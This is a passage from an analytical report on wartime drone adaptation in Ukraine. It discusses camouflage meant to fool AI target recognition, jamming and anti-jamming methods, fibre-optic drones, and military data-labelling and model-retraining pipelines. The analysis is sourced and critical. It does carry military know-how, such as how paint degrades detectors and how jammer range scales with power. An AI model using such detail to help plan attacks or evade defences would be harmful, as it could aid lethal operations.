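On 3 June Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, said on Army TV that the paint would not stop Ukrainian forces from burning the trucks. UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026) reports the interview but gives no strike figures. Kolesnyk had an obvious interest in discouraging the practice. Even if his claim is true, it may not be evidence about the models, because a pilot watching the video can easily see a striped truck. Newdick points out that the paint makes a truck more conspicuous to people, so it helps only when no person is watching.

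Commentators disagreed about which part of an attack the paint was meant to disrupt. A Russian blogger, quoted in Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage*, said it was supposed to confuse the Hornet during the final phase of flight. Newdick thought it was probably meant to hide trucks from software that searches for targets by itself. The search is the more plausible weak point, since new paint has little effect on a simple tracker and strong stripes may even make a truck easier to follow.

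*Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (11 June 2026), a comment from the British defence think tank RUSI, lists factors that the camouflage's effect would depend on, including the quality of the sensors and algorithms, the use of thermal cameras alongside ordinary ones, and whether the paint also reduces the heat that a truck gives off. Newdick likewise expects infrared cameras to have less trouble with the patterns, especially at longer wavelengths. A unit with thermal cameras might therefore not need to retrain its targeting AI.

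Ukrainian developers could also train drones to look for the stripes, Newdick suggests, because nothing else on the battlefield looks like a zebra-striped truck. This would still require retraining, but the drones could then use the stripes to tell military trucks from the civilian traffic around them.

By July the outcome was still unclear. *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory, 2026) quotes the laboratory's Humphreys as saying that striped trucks are unlikely to appear in training data, so an AI may fail to recognise them. The laboratory offers no test of this, but it expects such tactics to spread as AI takes over more of the work. No official or commentator gave strike rates for painted and unpainted trucks on the same roads in the same weeks, and only that comparison could show whether the stripes protected anyone.

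In August, a Russian Telegram channel quoted in Lenta.ru's *Влияние дронов с ИИ на маскировку в зоне СВО оценили* (2026) claimed that machine vision on a Russian drone had found a Ukrainian armoured vehicle under trees. It said the software recognised the vehicle from fragments of its shape, its movement and changes between video frames. The channel supports Russia's war and relied on footage of one successful strike. Failed searches rarely appear online, so the video cannot show how often tree cover still works.

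### Tyres on bombers

Russia had already tried a cheaper disguise. From about August 2023, crews laid old tyres across the wings and fuselages of bombers, and a satellite photograph from 28 August shows them on a Tu-95 at Engels air base. In the same period, Russia shaded its Crimea-based warships to break up their outlines. It also painted the outlines of aircraft and submarines on the concrete at its bases to attract missiles.

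Some missiles and drones find their target by matching the camera's view against a stored picture. If a recent photograph exists, an operator can replace the picture, which is much less work than retraining. A trained detector is harder to update. In September 2024 Schuyler Moore said that many computer vision models struggle to recognise an aeroplane from above once there are tyres on its wings. Moore gave this as a classic unclassified example, a year after the tyres first appeared.

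The tyres may no longer have protected the bombers after a year. Moore did not say which models had trouble, or whether anyone had retrained them. Newdick, summarising Moore's argument, warns that programmers could spend too much time on such problems for very little gain, because the next disguise would undo their work. By the reasoning of the cost formulas, a unit in this position may do best not to retrain at all, and to aim at the aircraft's parking place instead.

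### How many drones depend on a trained model

In 2024 the Ukrainian military began buying 10,000 drones with AI functions, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million that the country built that year. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War concluded that neither side was using AI drones at scale. In April 2026 CSIS concluded that Russia had probably fielded a fully autonomous drone, the V2U. Both conclusions can be right, since Russia could field the V2U without using AI drones at scale.

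They also use different definitions. The Institute for the Study of War does not count a drone as fully AI-enabled if it only follows a target that a person has chosen. CSIS counts this function as AI and finds it on every mass-produced version of the Molniya, a cheap Russian attack drone. The Molniya's software follows a moving object that stands out from its background without classifying it.

| Drone | What the software does | Exposure to new paint | Reported scale |
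|---|---|---|---|
| Molniya-2 | Follows a high-contrast object that the operator has marked | Low | About 2,200 launches in September 2025 |
| Lancet | Helps to recognise the target and refines the final approach | Partial, since an operator takes part | About 400 launches in September 2025 |
| V2U | Searches for, identifies and selects targets | High | 30 to 50 launches a day during tests in spring 2025, if the institute's unnamed swarm drone is the V2U |

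The Institute for the Study of War did not name the drone used in those tests, but the drone's 3-kilogram warhead, onboard computer and coloured wings match CSIS's description of the V2U. At that rate Russia would launch 900 to 1,500 a month, more than twice the Lancet figure for September. That would still be few compared with the hundreds of thousands of ordinary attack drones that both sides use.

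CSIS relies on Ukrainian examinations of intercepted V2U drones. Drones from June and July 2025 contained modems for the mobile phone network, so an operator could have had some contact with them. Those from October and November had no modem or other external link. The best-known incident came earlier, in May 2025, when seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked. If they carried modems like the ones found a month later, an operator may have taken part. CSIS also says it is inferring that the drones recognise one another by the markings on their wings.

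Newer reports are mixed on both autonomy and performance. Onboard software reportedly chose the final target in the Zaporizhzhia attack of July 2026, but the Texas laboratory wrote that same month that remote human operators still flew the drones on the battlefield. Manufacturers and officials told CSIS that recognition worked at an average of 1 kilometre in combat. However, the Institute for the Study of War cites a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years and said in May 2025 that the technology was still raw. The manufacturer said the cameras on small attack drones could not recognise targets at 500 metres.

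The V2U, which has no pilot to correct a mistake, reportedly runs YOLOv5, a widely used open-source detector. Russian engineers can load new weights onto each batch before launch, so updates could reach the field quickly. Collecting new training examples is harder, because a V2U without a modem sends back no video. Russia also has a reconnaissance version that lands by parachute, and its recordings could provide some of the missing footage.

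## What cases show about answers that need no retraining

A remotely piloted drone usually depends on three radio signals: the pilot's commands, the video it sends back, and satellite navigation. Both armies in Ukraine jam these signals, and both keep changing their drones to get round the jamming. Retraining a recognition model doesn't restore a lost signal, so the jamming contest helps show how much of wartime adaptation is machine learning.

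### Fixed frequencies

A jammer transmits noise on the frequency that the drone's receiver uses. Radio signals weaken with the square of distance. If the pilot transmits with power S and the jammer puts power J into the same channel, the noise drowns out the commands when, roughly,

distance to jammer < distance to pilot × √(J/S)

If the jammer and the pilot's transmitter have equal power, the drone loses its link once it is closer to the jammer than to the pilot. An attack drone flies away from its pilot and towards the enemy, so it reaches that point on most missions. Terrain, antennas and signal design change the distance at which the link fails.

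The American company Skydio sent Ukraine its X2 drone, which used static frequencies. Skydio told CSIS that it had designed the X2 to US military requirements from the early 2010s, which assumed use in places like Iraq and Afghanistan, where jamming was rare. In Ukraine, Russian jamming broke the X2's communications, shortened its range and damaged Skydio's reputation. Company teams visited Ukraine more than 30 times between 2022 and 2024 and used what they learned to develop a new drone, the X10D. Unmanned Systems Technology's *Skydio delivers X10D sUAS, debuts dynamic channel switching* (2024) describes how the X10D monitors interference in flight and moves to a clearer channel.

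Skydio's engineers also raised the height at which its drones can navigate by camera, without satellites, from 30 metres to 300, by improving conventional geometric methods and using a large stock of the company's own data. The company kept refining its target recognition over the same years, but the X2 had failed because of its radio, which a better recognition model would not have fixed.

### Frequency hopping and wideband jamming

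If a drone keeps switching channels, the jammer has to follow it or cover every channel at once. If the link hops among 100 channels and the jammer can't follow, it has to spread its power over all of them. Its power on any one channel then falls to a hundredth, and the distance from which it can block the link falls to a tenth. With the pilot 5 km away and transmitters of equal power, the jammer now has to be within 500 metres of the drone.

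In spring 2024 Ukrainian programmers brought this kind of protection to large numbers of cheap attack drones. They wrote new firmware, the software built into a device's electronics, for the radio receiver (MILELRS) and the flight controller (MILBETA). Both programs adapted civilian software and ran on parts that soldiers already used. *Speed and Risk* (Schwennesen, Hardy and Remler, 2026) explains that even the earliest versions encrypted the link, changed frequency and combined several receivers. It also says that Ukrainian drones stopped falling out of the sky, which may overstate the effect, because the account relies heavily on Ukrainian engineers and Schwennesen holds a Ukrainian parliamentary medal.

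Russian units then jammed the video instead. An analogue video signal covers a wide band and is fairly strong, so it is easy to find, and a pilot who sees only static cannot steer. Ukrainian engineers moved the video to unusual frequencies, some of them crowded with satellite traffic, and flew relays that kept the pilot's station away from the jamming. Digital video resists jamming better but takes longer to arrive. Schwennesen reports in *Eyewitness to war* that a delay of 100 milliseconds rather than 20 can decide whether an attack succeeds, so analogue video remained dominant on drones at the front.

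Russia could have had encrypted drone links first. The Russian developer Aleksandr Barashkov built one in 2023, but military buyers initially derided it and kept ordering drones with ordinary civilian radios. Ukrainian crews learned to take over those drones with false commands. Procurement caused the delay, so more engineers would not have helped Russia.

A wideband jammer doesn't need to know which channel a drone uses, but it needs far more power and equipment. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army based on 38 interviews, found that drones' operating frequencies spread from two main bands in 2023 to roughly 300 to 1,200 megahertz by 2025. Jamming along the front did not cover that whole range. Wideband jamming also disrupts the jammer's own side. Some Ukrainian units switch off their jammers to let friendly drones pass, which leaves the units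 more exposed to Russian drones.

Crews can also find answers by watching how a drone behaves. *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026) describes a unit that noticed that some Russian drones turn back to the last place where they had a signal. The crew switches its jammer on and off, and the drone goes back and forth until it runs out of fuel. For a time, the unit could also send a false command that made drones disconnect from their operators and fall. The commander expects soldiers to identify unfamiliar signals and work out countermeasures themselves. Thomas Withington, an electronic warfare analyst, told the reporters that "any advantage you get is temporary".

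### Fibre-optic cable

A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin glass cable behind it, and the commands and video travel through the cable as light. It needs no radio link, so radio jamming cannot block its signal. Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio expert, documented the first Russian ones on 7 March 2024, and Molloy reports that Ukrainians had replicated them a week later. Ukrainians already knew of the idea. One manufacturer told Molloy that their company had built a fibre-optic drone in 2022 but found it too expensive, at $1,000 for 500 metres of cable.

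Cheaper cable made the drones practical, and their use surged in autumn 2024, especially in Russia's Kursk region, according to CEPA's *A New and More Deadly Drone on Russia's Battlefields*. Vivdych's *20% to 70%* (2026) reports that by September 2026 such drones made up 70% of those Ukraine's National Guard used, up from about a fifth.

The weight of the cable limits how far a fibre-optic drone can fly. Forces News' *Ukraine and Russia deploy next-level fibre-optic drones which avoid electronic jamming* gives 1.5 kg for a 10 km reel. The typical range was 15 to 25 km in January 2026, and some drones have since reportedly reached 40 to 50 km. *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km Long* (Safronov, 2026) reports that 100 km reels are now on sale in Russia. If they weigh the same per kilometre, each would weigh 15 kg, too much for a small quadcopter. That may be one reason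 to put cables on winged drones, as Russia has done with its Molniya. NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026) reports that Russian forces increased their use of these drones in November.

No electronic countermeasure has ended the cable's advantage, so defenders attack the drone itself. Soldiers in Molloy's study asked for hunting shotguns, because a rifle rarely hits a small object moving at 60 km/h. In the woods of Kursk, pilots had to fly slowly to avoid snagging the cable, which made the drones easier to shoot. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, also lists physical barriers, radar tripwires, acoustic sensors and experimental AI detection among the defences. Acoustic sensors and AI detection can depend on trained models, so defending against these drones may create new retraining work.

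Cable also depends on suppliers. The Moscow Times' *A revolution in drone warfare* (2026) describes Ukraine's reliance on Chinese spools as increasingly problematic. In February 2026, Ukraine's drone forces presented their own spool, the Silkworm.

### Last-mile guidance

Many Russian vehicles and positions carry small jammers that reach 200 to 300 metres. Last-mile guidance can get a drone past them if the pilot locks on to the target from farther away. At 60 km/h, the software has to steer for only 18 seconds to cross a 300-metre zone. Ukrainian military and company interviewees told CSIS that this kind of guidance raised the success rate of strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, says that AI guidance makes the Hornet and similar drones much more resistant to jamming.

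The pilot needs a working link until the software locks on, so long-range jamming can still prevent the attack from starting. Of the responses to jamming described here, only guidance can involve a trained recognition model, though a simple tracker doesn't need one.

Cable and guidance software solve the same problem, but cable needs a pilot to control every drone until impact, and that pilot can refuse. A government that wanted to rely on fewer people would have a reason to choose software even where cable worked better.

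### The V-BAT and seven jammers

Shield AI, an American company, makes a nine-foot surveillance drone called the V-BAT. The first ones it sent to Ukraine could not cope with jammed communications and GPS. *Shield AI took its drones from the ‘Batcave’ to the battlefield* (Mathews, 2025) reports that the company spent about eight months adding Hivemind, its autonomy software. In summer 2024 the V-BAT passed a two-day test against seven jammers meant to bring it down, according to Ukrainian documents that *Fortune* reviewed.

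Even after that result, sceptics on the NATO and American sides wanted a trial in combat, Shield AI's president, Brandon Tseng, says in Defense One's *US-made jam-resistant drones helped Ukrainians cut through Russia EW* (2024). In August 2024 a V-BAT flew about 100 km past the front, found Russian air-defence missiles and passed their position to Ukrainian rocket artillery. Shield AI engineers supported the mission in the field.

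The dates are slightly inconsistent. According to CSIS, the V-BATs that arrived in early summer 2024 still relied on frequency hopping and stronger radio links, and Hivemind was introduced in the later demonstration. But Mathews says the eight months of work came before the summer tests. The eight-month figure is therefore approximate, and most of the details come from the company.

Shield AI sells Hivemind as AI, but the function that mattered under jamming was state estimation. The software combines readings from cameras, motion sensors and, when available, GPS, and calculates the position, orientation and speed that best fit them. This doesn't require classifying targets, so a change in how a target looks, such as a repainted truck, doesn't affect it.

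### Russia's Geran

The Geran is the Russian version of Iran's Shahed, a long-range drone that originally flew a preset route to fixed coordinates. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* describes four years of changes to the drone, nearly all in electronics, radio, explosives and mechanics.

The Geran drone navigates by satellite, so Ukraine jams the satellite signal. Russia responded with an antenna that has several elements and electronics that combine their signals to cancel noise from a jammer's direction. An antenna with N elements can cancel N − 1 sources of interference. The Geran had four elements in 2023, eight in a new circular layout by January 2025, and 16 by March 2025. Jamming still worked some of the time. A Ukrainian Air Force official said in early 2026 that it stopped nearly half of the drones in some night attacks.

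Russia also changed the Geran's communications. In November 2023 a Geran flew with a mobile-phone modem in a 3D-printed box taped to its tail. Ukrainian analysts thought that it reported the drone's position over Ukraine's phone network, so that operators could see where contact ended and route later drones around the air defences there. A standard version had appeared by early 2025. In summer 2025 Russia added radios that let each drone relay signals for the others, and operators could then steer Gerans in flight. By early 2026 every Geran series had these radios. Russia also tried a Starlink terminal in 2024 but did not adopt it as standard equipment.

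Russia fitted its drones with a jet engine to outrun interceptors, doubling their top speed to about 300 miles per hour. The old airframe was too weak for sharp manoeuvres at that speed, so Russia introduced two new designs in 2026. Ukraine has partly caught up. Its commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, said on 6 December 2026 that it was shooting down 80% of the jet-powered drones (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*).

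CSIS puts the pace of this adaptation at weeks, but most of the dated steps are months apart. The taped-on modem took more than a year to become standard. Ukraine's interception rate rose from 77% in February 2024 to 97% in May. An apparently Russian technical report attributed the rise to a badly arranged antenna, and the antenna's circular replacement was in use by the following January. The estimate of weeks fits delivery better, as Ukrainian forces shot down one Geran a week after a worker had installed its satellite receiver.

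Computer vision appears in this history only as a feature of one of the cameras, but that may be changing. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that drones with autonomous guidance struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026 and that some Russian designs can now find and select targets without an operator. Analysts also suspect that Russia is flying jet-powered drones by day, when they are less effective, to train and calibrate such systems.

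### What skills the answers required

| Countermeasure | Answer | Main skills | Reported time to field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming of the X2's fixed frequencies | A new drone that changes channel | Radio, electronics, firmware | About 2 years |
| Jamming of control links on small drones | Encrypted, hopping links | Firmware, radio | In wide use from spring 2024, start unknown |
| Hopping control links | Jamming the video instead | Radio, tactics | Not reported |
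| Jamming of all radio links | Fibre-optic cable | Mechanics, electronics | 1 week to copy, about 6 months to wide use |
| Fibre-optic drones | Shotguns and barriers | Tactics, mechanics | Not reported |
| Small jammers near the target | Last-mile guidance | Machine learning, firmware | Not reported |
| Jamming of the V-BAT's radio and GPS | Software that estimates position | Firmware, electronics | About 8 months |
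| Jamming of the Geran's satellite navigation | From 4 to 16 antenna elements | Radio, electronics | About 20 months |
| Air defences on the Geran's route | Modem that reports its position | Electronics, radio | Over a year from trial to standard |
| Interceptors | Jet engine, then new airframes | Mechanics | About 2 years |

Only one of the ten answers required machine learning, and some versions of that one do without it. The rate at which Ukrainian or Russian forces change their drones therefore greatly overstates how often they must retrain a model and how many machine-learning engineers an army needs. The table does not measure the true share of work that requires machine learning, because it counts answers instead of hours and because most of the cases come from the radio contest, where few people would expect a recognition model to help.

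Armies can also respond to jamming by using more drones. Pettyjohn (2024), in *Evolution Not Revolution*, found that in the first two years of the war both sides bought more cheap drones instead of hardening commercial ones against jamming, which would have cost notably more.

An answer that involves no machine learning for one side can still create retraining work for the other. Russia fitted drones with jet engines for speed, but a jet sounds different from a petrol engine, so Ukraine would have needed recordings of the new sound for its Zvook microphones. An army can also be affected by changing its own radios, because digital video and relays alter the picture that reaches the ground, and a model that searches this footage may become less accurate.

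### The engineers who would remain

Even if software did all the retraining, an army in this kind of war would still need people to keep its drones connected. Writing the code may take few of them, since small teams produced the MILELRS and MILBETA firmware. Copying can reduce the number further, and Russia has recovered the firmware and put great effort into using it. Deploying the code takes more people. Schwennesen and colleagues note that the new video systems add to the work of configuring and fitting equipment at the front, where the same people increasingly serve as both technicians and operators.

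The company that runs a communications network can also restrict its use. SpaceX blocked Russian users in Ukraine from its Starlink satellites on 1 February 2026, which weakened Russia's longer-range strikes on supply lines, according to the Institute for the Study of War in *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign*. In November, new speed limits on Starshield, SpaceX's military service, affected Ukrainian crews who intercept drones. Kryzhanivska reports that after three days every mission that relied on the service had failed. Retraining a model would not have solved either army's problem.

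AI has begun to take on some of the radio work. According to Schwennesen and colleagues, Ukrainian operators and technicians increasingly use AI language tools, along with online chat groups, to solve configuration problems in the field. In July 2026 the defence contractor L3Harris (2026) and Shield AI announced a test flight in which drones detected, analysed and responded to electromagnetic threats without human intervention. This is weak evidence about how the drones would handle signals that nobody has met before, because it is a company's own account and engineers normally choose the threats on a test range in advance.

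No AI agent (a model that plans and carries out multi-step computer work) wrote firmware to defeat a new jammer in either case. Such agents may suit the coding, since much of the existing software is open source. But someone still has to do the physical work, which means recording the enemy's new signal, fitting the changed parts and flying the drone near real jammers, as Ukrainian testers did with the V-BAT.

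## What programme records show about automating the pipeline

Ukraine, Russia and the United States have described how they turn combat footage into new targeting models. Most of these descriptions come from ministries and vendors with something to promote. They are more useful for learning who does which part of the work than for judging how well the models perform.

### How Avengers got its labels

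In 2022 no company sold software that could pick out Russian equipment in drone video, so the volunteers who became the Avengers team set out to build models to help analysts label the equipment. To train those models, people first had to label footage by hand. CSIS reports that the team's labelling rules covered picture resolution, seasonal variations and metadata (the data stored with each video). These rules produced one large, consistent collection that the team can filter into smaller ones.

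That collection has grown to 5 million labelled frames, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. At 30 frames a second, they would make only 46 hours of video, so most of the value lies in which frames people chose. Papadopoulos, Uijlings and colleagues (2017) report in *Extreme clicking for efficient object annotation* that drawing one high-quality box in the usual way takes 35 seconds. At that rate, drawing one box per frame would take one person about 48,600 hours, or 24 years of full-time work.

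Few of those labelling hours require an engineer. Once somebody has written the labelling rules, a volunteer who can tell a howitzer from a rocket launcher can draw the boxes around objects in the images. Labelling needs more people than any other part of the pipeline, but they are easy to replace.

The team's choice of many small models over one large one adds to the engineers' work. Filtering the collection for each model takes little effort, but engineers have to train and test each one individually (Avengers keeps separate footage for testing).

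People also produce records useful for training while doing other work. In VEZHA, Ukraine's live video system, software ranks the incoming streams by how much is happening in them, and several operators can watch one stream and log what they see. The system attaches screenshots and details to each event. Operators make these entries to direct fire, but an entry that gives the vehicle type, location and picture is close to being a training label.

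### Two million checked strikes

The largest source of such by-products is strike video. *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* (Averre, 2026) describes how Ukrainian troops upload video of each strike to DELTA, the army's battlefield management system, and specialists at Brave1 check it. Units earn points for confirmed hits and spend them on new equipment. The points give soldiers a reason to upload video but also to exaggerate, so someone has to check.

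Recorded hits rose from about 105,800 in January 2026 to 257,264 in October. If a specialist needs one minute per video, checking October's 8,300 hits a day would take 17 people working full days, compared with 7 in January. That is a small staff for so many videos, but the work grows with every extra drone unless software takes over some of the checking.

In a strike video, the target starts as a few pixels and ends up filling the picture. Once a person has identified it in the last frames, tracking software can follow it back and label many earlier frames from that one judgement, including the distant views that are hardest for people to label.

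The strike videos are a biased sample, though, because they show only vehicles that a crew found and hit. If a new paint scheme works, the painted trucks don't appear in the videos, so a model trained on strikes learns least about the disguises that succeed. People can fill part of the gap by searching reconnaissance footage again later.

### Training on data that never leaves

Ukraine now lets companies train AI models on its frontline footage without handing the footage over. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine launches platform for testing AI models based on frontline data* (2026) reported the opening of the Brave1 Dataroom on 20 January. The platform runs on the American company Palantir's software and began with ordinary and thermal images of aerial targets, mainly Shahed drones. Soldiers collect the material, and companies use it to train, test and validate their own models, according to the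 Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*. The images were taken in different weather, at different times of day and with different sensors, according to the ministry's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*.

Avengers Labs does the same for the 5 million frames, which also include tanks, artillery, air defences and infantry. Yurii Myronenko, the defence ministry's inspector general, says in UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s Exclusive War Data Trains AI* that developers submit their training and validation code to a secure platform, which runs the training without letting them copy or extract the data. The developers still write the code, read the results and decide what to try next.

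Companies have produced models quickly under this arrangement. By late November 2026, more than 130 firms had developed over 1,000 models for intercepting aerial targets in the Dataroom, and the ministry planned to merge it with Avengers Labs, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Платформи Brave1 Dataroom та Avengers Labs об'єднають для створення AI-моделей*. Far fewer products have reached the front. RBC-Ukraine's *Britain to test drone AI on Ukraine’s Avengers Labs platform* reported in September that more than 30 Ukrainian firms used Avengers Labs and that three products tested there were in use on the battlefield. The two counts come from different platforms, and many of the 1,000 models are probably trial versions. Still, training a model no longer seems to be what holds companies back. Testing it, fitting it to a drone and selling it to the army may take longer.

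Foreign firms face further delays. Britain signed its access agreement in August 2026, and Livingstone (2026) reported in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* that the government was still inviting up to a dozen companies to submit proposals a month later. By 20 November, 92 had applied and 12 had been successful. Ukraine also anonymises the data and releases it only after a delay, to protect soldiers who are still fighting. Any such delay adds to the time a British company needs to respond to new camouflage.

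The platforms have not visibly raised accuracy. The ministry still gives the 70% detection rate that it reported for Avengers in 2025, although the system now processes more than 100,000 video streams a month, twice the number in earlier statements. Without measurement dates, it is unclear whether the ministry measured again or is repeating the old result. If it did measure again, a steady 70% against an enemy who keeps changing camouflage nets and paint would mean that retraining has kept up.

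The ministry lists two main uses for models trained on this data. One is last-mile guidance. In the other, a drone enters an assigned area, detects a target by itself and acts "in accordance with the mission logic".

### Russia's video service

Russia announced a similar service in October 2026. Militarnyi's *Russia Gives Drone Developers Access to a Large Video Dataset* reports that the service offers footage from attack drones, multicopters and winged drones, and that more than 40 organisations involved in AI training have connected to it. The defence ministry also wrote a "unified, standardized classifier" for the data. In Russian official usage, "classifier" often means a catalogue of categories, so this is probably a common list of labels, comparable to the Avengers rules, rather than a trained model.

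Developers send their results back to the service, which checks that they are complete and in the required format. This check is easy to automate, but it can't verify that a box marked "tank" contains a tank. Russia plans to put the resulting networks into combat drones in the future, so the service is little evidence of how quickly Russia can update the drones it already flies.

### Labelling with a machine's help

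Enabled Intelligence, an American data-labelling company, has half a million hours of drone footage from Ukraine. Hale (2026) reports in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage'* that it will be used to train models for drones. Approved users in the United States, Ukraine and NATO countries can work with the footage, according to UNITED24 Media's *500,000 Hours of Ukraine Combat Footage*. One person would need 250 working years to watch it all at normal speed, so software has to do most of the searching. There are three common ways to divide the work between software and people.

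In machine-assisted labelling, a model draws the boxes and people correct them. Papadopoulos, Uijlings and colleagues tested an extreme version in *We don't need no bounding-boxes* (2016), where annotators only accepted or rejected the boxes that the software proposed. The software then retrained on the accepted boxes and proposed better ones for the rest. This cut labelling time by a factor of six to nine, and the resulting detectors were almost as good as ones trained on hand-drawn boxes. At that rate, labelling Ukraine's 5 million frames would take about three to four working years instead of 24.

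Those pictures showed everyday objects such as cats and bicycles, and the annotators knew which objects each picture contained. An annotator looking at a tree line doesn't know whether it hides a howitzer. If the software proposes no box there, the annotator has nothing to reject, so a howitzer that the old model misses can easily be missing from the new training set too. Stein and colleagues had people add missing boxes as well as remove false ones, which is slower but avoids this problem.

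Active learning saves labour by choosing which pictures people should label. A common method is to train several copies of a model from different random starting points and send people the frames on which the copies disagree. *Scalable Active Learning for Object Detection* (Haussmann, Fenzi and colleagues, 2020), a study from the chip company Nvidia, compared frames chosen this way with frames that experts had picked to improve detection at night. The automatic choice raised accuracy about three times as much for pedestrians and more than four times as much for bicycles. The malware study described earlier also used active learning, but relied on a single model's confidence. Active learning can miss confident mistakes. If every copy takes an inflatable tank for a real one, the copies agree and the frame isn't sent to a person.

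The cheapest method is to train a model on its own labels. In *A Simple Semi-Supervised Learning Framework for Object Detection* (2020), Sohn, Zhang and colleagues trained a detector on a small labelled set and ran it on unlabelled pictures. They kept only the boxes with a confidence of at least 0.9 and trained a second detector on both sets. They distorted the unlabelled pictures so that the second detector could not just copy the first. When people labelled 5% of the COCO pictures, the second detector reached a strict AP of 24.4%, while ordinary training with twice as many labels reached 23.9%.

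Halving the labels is useful, but the method fails on objects that the detector scores below the 0.9 threshold. Suppose a detector finds ordinary Russian trucks with a confidence of 0.95 and striped ones with a confidence of 0.4. The method labels only the ordinary trucks for the new training set. The second detector gets better at finding the trucks that the first could already find, but it learns to treat striped trucks as background because they appear in its training pictures without a box. Self-labelling therefore suits slow changes and works badly against a sudden new disguise.

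### Project Maven's bill for labelling

The best-known American programme is Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to search drone video for objects of interest. In February 2024 Bloomberg reported that soldiers of the army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time. In snow Maven's accuracy fell below 30%, without any attempt to deceive it.

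Those numbers are out of date. Detectors have improved since, and the Pentagon has greatly expanded its use of Maven. In May 2025 it raised the ceiling on Palantir's contract for the Maven software to about $1.3 billion, and in March 2026 Reuters reported an order from Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg to make Maven a permanent, separately funded programme by the end of September. Neither step shows how accurate the detector is now, because the software also combines many kinds of data on one map, and commanders may value it even where the detector is mediocre.

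Maven's history shows that a rich military still buys a lot of data labelling. In September 2024 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which was then responsible for Maven's image recognition, announced that it would seek bids for labelling worth up to $708 million. At an assumed $100,000 per person per year, that would pay for about 7,000 person-years of work, although some of the money would go on software and management. The agency planned for human labour on this scale even though it had access to machine-assisted labelling.

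### How Project AMMO cut its update time

The US Navy's Project AMMO uses models to search sonar and other data from underwater drones for mines. The models go out of date partly because the seabed varies from place to place. An official quoted by Latent AI said the bottom of the Red Sea looks different from the bottom off Hawaii. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, chose five companies to build a pipeline for updating the models.

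In a Navy exercise in the autumn of 2023, the new pipeline cut the time for a model update by 97%, from six months to a few days, according to Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs*. By the formula for an opponent who changes in steps, a model facing a new kind of mine every six weeks would never be current with a six-month delay. With a delay of five and a half days (3% of six months), it would be current 87% of the time.

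Domino Data Lab, the main contractor, says that retraining time fell from twelve months to two weeks (96%) and that the time to deploy models to the underwater drones fell from six months to two weeks (92%). Two weeks is still longer than "a few days". The difference matters against an opponent that adapts quickly, because a model with a two-week delay is never current if the enemy changes every two weeks.

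These figures all compare elapsed time, not labour. Suppose an old update took six months because the data spent five months waiting for shipping, approval or a contract, and engineers worked on it for one. A new pipeline could remove all the waiting without reducing the engineering work. Exercises are also scheduled in advance, so engineers can have data and staff ready, and the pipeline may run much faster than it does on an ordinary day.

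AMMO's contractors give a better idea of what it automated. Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025) names Latent AI, Weights & Biases, Fiddler AI and Arize AI alongside Domino. Latent AI's software shrinks models to fit small devices, Weights & Biases keeps records of training runs, and Fiddler and Arize watch for models that are getting worse. Domino provides the common workspace, so users don't need a separate login and data connection for each tool. Such software makes engineers faster, but someone still has to decide what a monitoring alarm means and which sonar images to add.

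In May 2026 the US Navy turned to Domino for help against Iranian mines. *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options* (Stone, 2026) describes speed as central to the company's pitch and the Navy's bet on it. Update times from that operation would be better evidence than those from an exercise, because Iran wants its mines to stay hidden.

### Tesla's "Operation Vacation"

The car maker Tesla tried to automate the whole retraining loop, with far more data than any army has. Andrej Karpathy, who led its AI work until 2022, called the goal Operation Vacation because the engineers should be able to go on holiday while the driving software kept improving.

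Karpathy described the method at a computer vision conference in 2021, after Tesla had trained its cars to estimate distance and speed without radar. The new model ran in customers' cars without controlling them. Engineers had written 221 triggers, rules that told a car to save a clip when, for example, the camera and radar readings differed. Large models then labelled the clips, and people checked and cleaned the labels. Unlike the models in the car, the labelling models could use later frames, for example to work out where the car ahead had been while snow thrown up by a lorry hid it. After seven rounds of this process, Tesla had a million ten-second clips with 6 billion labels.

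At a company event that August, Tesla said it had collected 10,000 clips filmed in poor visibility and labelled them automatically within a week, and that this would have taken people several months.

Tesla dismissed about 200 people from a California office in June 2022, most of whom labelled video. But in February 2023, eighteen months after it had shown that software could do months of labelling in a week, Tesla still had 675 people on its labelling team in Buffalo, New York, according to figures it published in response to a dispute over a union drive there. This was probably in part because cheaper labels let the company use many more of them. Tesla also still needed engineers to write each trigger, and to rebuild much of the system when it changed its design to a network that learns directly from videos of human driving.

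Tesla had three advantages that a drone unit lacks. Its cars return home and can upload their clips over Wi-Fi, while an attack drone is destroyed. Its drivers brake and steer, which reveals when the software has misjudged something. And other road users don't disguise their cars to fool the software. The nearest military equivalent to the driver is the pilot who marks a target, because each mark records what an experienced person saw in that picture. Drones that choose their own targets don't produce those labels.

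### Which of the seven jobs software has taken over

| Job | What software does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the failure | Monitors models (AMMO), saves clips that match a trigger (Tesla) | Write the triggers, find the cause |
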